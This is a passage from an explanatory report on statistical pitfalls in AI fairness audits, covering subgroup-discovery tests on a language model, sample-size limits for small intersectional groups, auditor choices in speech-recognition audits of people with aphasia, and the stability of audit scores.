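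Repantis and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on a task they had designed, which required looking up codes in linked tables, and on samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2. They also ran simulations to see how often the procedure reports false patterns and how often it finds real ones:

| | Table lookup | MuSiQue | LongBench v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 160 | 150 | 115 |
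| Properties tested | 10 | 7 | 41 |
| Patterns confirmed | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance of a false report, JANUS | 3.3% | 2.6% | 8.5% |
| Chance of a false report, Benjamini–Hochberg with the same held-out check | 1.4% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| Chance that JANUS confirms a real 15-point gap | 8.7% | 9.7% | 3.8% |

Five of the six confirmed patterns involved questions that needed a long chain of lookups. The model got 65% of those questions wrong, compared with 7.5% of the other questions. The sixth pattern was a lower error rate when the relevant rows came late in the tables.

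A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how much a selected gap can shrink. Of 34 properties, 20 had a gap of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one had a larger gap than 95% of the decoys. That gap fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the held-out set.

The decoys added little. Benjamini–Hochberg with a 10% limit selected the same six patterns, selected none on the benchmarks, and made fewer false reports in the simulations. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's false reports on LongBench v2 from 8.4% to 3.7%. The held-out check mattered more because it removed most of the false selections under both methods.

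The low chance of finding a real gap is the more serious problem for fairness audits. A gap had to reach 36 or 37 points in the first two settings, and 46 or 47 in the third, to have about an 80% chance of being confirmed. Most disparities in audits of speech and face recognition are far smaller, so an audit of this size would miss nearly all of them.

### The dispute over very small groups

Intersectional groups, which combine attributes such as gender and ethnicity, can be too small for any of these methods. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,592 groups from three yes-or-no attributes, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and 12 nationalities or localities. Herron and colleagues recommend 35 speakers per group to detect a 10-point difference in WER, so a speech audit of all 2,592 groups would need more than 90,000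 speakers.

If a group is too small, no result can be statistically significant evidence of discrimination. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum group sizes for yes-or-no decisions. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, before the result is significant. Even with no discrimination, the model would reject all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9³⁵).

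Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, issue a "certificate of fairness" if the confidence interval for the disparity includes zero, meaning the disparity is not statistically significant. Testing fewer people makes the certificate easier to get because it widens the interval. If the overall failure rate were 5%, the subgroup with 5 failures among 50 speakers would pass, although the interval for its disparity runs from about −1 to 16 points and so includes failure rates up to about 21%, four times the average.

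Three of the same researchers, Tang, Xie and Zhu, later proposed testing whether a disparity exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets in advance (*Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, 2026). This separates a detectable gap from an unacceptable one. They offer a strict test for formally declaring a violation and more sensitive tests for early warnings. The sensitive tests miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms when the disparity is near the tolerance. However, both kinds of test start from the assumption that the disparity is acceptable, so passing them is still weak evidence that it is acceptable when the group is small.

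Himmelreich and colleagues describe the choice as one between an optimist, who presumes a model is fair until the data show otherwise, and a pessimist, who presumes the opposite. Both judge whether the model is accurate enough for each group, not whether it is equally accurate for all. The table applies their formulas to a required accuracy of 85%:

| Measured accuracy | People tested | Plausible range | Optimist's verdict | Pessimist's verdict |
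|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 71% to 89% | Fair | Unfair |
| 80% | 500 | 77% to 83% | Unfair | Unfair |
| 90% | 50 | 83% to 97% | Fair | Unfair |
| 90% | 500 | 88% to 92% | Fair | Fair |

The first two rows show the main objection to the optimist's rule, which is that it gives developers a reason not to collect more data. A model that is 80% accurate passes with 50 people and fails with 500. Himmelreich and colleagues make a similar objection to the size-weighted measure of Kearns and colleagues. A 70-point gap scores 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data, but 0.14 if the auditor collects enough data to raise that share to 20%. With a limit of 0.01, the extra data alone would change the model's result from fair to unfair.

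The pessimist's rule encourages data collection but may be impossible to satisfy. Even if a model makes no mistakes, an auditor must test it on 59 people from a group to show with 95% confidence that its error rate for that group is below 5%. Some groups don't have 59 members whom an auditor could recruit, so a developer would fail the audit however good the model was.

Neither rule makes up for the missing information, so choosing between them means deciding who bears the risk of a mistake. The pessimist's rule makes more sense for a medical dictation system than for one that writes shopping lists. In either case, the auditor can report a third verdict, "undetermined", with the number of people and the interval, so that nobody mistakes a lack of data for a good result.

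### Text clean-up, group detail and error measure

Larger samples don't remove the effect of the auditor's choices. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, varied three such choices in an audit of six commercial recognisers, using interviews with 321 people with aphasia and 216 without it. The transcripts date from October 2023, so the product rankings are out of date.

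Cleaning up transcripts before scoring them, as the 2020 audit did, can greatly change a sentence's WER. Suppose somebody says "I I want, I want the um the red one" and the recogniser prints "I want the red one". The output omits five of the ten spoken words, so the WER is 0.50. If the auditor first removes hesitations and repetitions from the transcript, the WER is zero.

Mei and colleagues compared five levels of transcript clean-up, from none to removing filler words, word fragments, repeated words and repeated phrases. For speakers with aphasia, average WER changed by no more than 2 points between levels, but that was enough to reverse the ranking of OpenAI's Whisper and Amazon's recogniser. Whisper was significantly more accurate with minimal clean-up and significantly less accurate with the most extensive. All six people with aphasia who answered a question about clean-up preferred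 the cleanest version, but a speech therapist tracking a patient's recovery might need the repetitions.

How finely speakers were grouped mattered more. Averaged over the six speech recognisers, the word error rate was 7% for people without aphasia, 13% for those with fluent aphasia and 21% for those with non-fluent aphasia, who struggle to produce words. Whisper ranked third for people with anomic aphasia, a mild type, but last for those with global aphasia, the most severe. Only 12 people had global aphasia, so Whisper's last place is uncertain.

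Word error rate also did not capture a difference in the kind of error. Only Whisper invented whole phrases. It did so in at least 56 recordings, 53 of them by people with aphasia, which is at least 1.2% of their recordings, compared with 0.2% of other speakers' recordings. A customer who chose a recogniser by word error rate alone would not know about this risk.

Auditors also choose which factors to adjust for. After adjusting for age, education, background noise, the share of silence in the recording and other factors, Mei and colleagues found that aphasia raised WER by about 7 points. But long pauses are often part of aphasia, so while adjusting for silence helps isolate other causes, it also leaves some of the harm that people with aphasia experience out of the estimate.

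None of these choices removed the main disparity. All six recognisers did worse for speakers with aphasia in the standard audit, in a sample matched for age, education and other characteristics, and on every other error measure the researchers tried. So the evidence that the disparity exists is much stronger than the evidence about which product was best.

### How far small changes in the data move the result

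An audit's result can also change when the data change slightly, even if the model's decisions stay the same. *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (Maity, 2026) studies this for audits of individual fairness, which check whether similar people receive similar decisions. Such an audit typically finds each person's k most similar people, or neighbours, in the data and compares the model's predictions for them. A small measurement error can replace one neighbour with another and so change the score.

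Suppose every person's data can shift by at most ε. The distance between any two people then changes by at most 2ε. A person's neighbour can move 2ε further away while somebody outside the neighbourhood moves 2ε closer, so the difference between their distances can shrink by 4ε. If the nearest outsider was originally more than 4ε further away than the furthest neighbour, the neighbours stay the same and so does the audit score. For example, if the furthest neighbour is at a distance of 1.0 and the nearest outsider is at 1.3, no shift below 0.075 can change the score.

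If some neighbours do change, the score moves by at most:

M × (number of people who enter or leave the neighbourhood) / k

Here M is the largest possible size of a single comparison, and the score is the average of the k comparisons. Maity defines the audit's volatility as the average movement over many random shifts. In tests on three datasets, volatility rose with the size of the shift and was well below the theoretical limit. It was highest when the score depended only on the worst neighbour, and lower when the score used a median or an average that excluded the extremes.

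The theory does not cover audits that compare recorded groups, because those don't use neighbours, but their results can be unstable too. Ferrara and colleagues randomly split the COMPAS data 20 times, then trained and audited a model on each split. For one small subgroup, a rule that flags any gap above 10 points found unfair treatment in about half the splits. Their own test, which allows for the size of the subgroup, found no significant gap in any of them. The test gave the same result each time because the subgroup was too small to prove anything, so the result doesn't show that the model was fair.

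An auditor can measure this sensitivity by repeating the whole audit with different samples of speakers and different settings. Five levels of clean-up, two ways of averaging WER and three error measures already make 30 versions, and an auditor who chose among them after seeing the results could often get the verdict they wanted. As with the choice of prompts for a language model, the remedy is to choose the main version in advance and publish the other 29 beside it.
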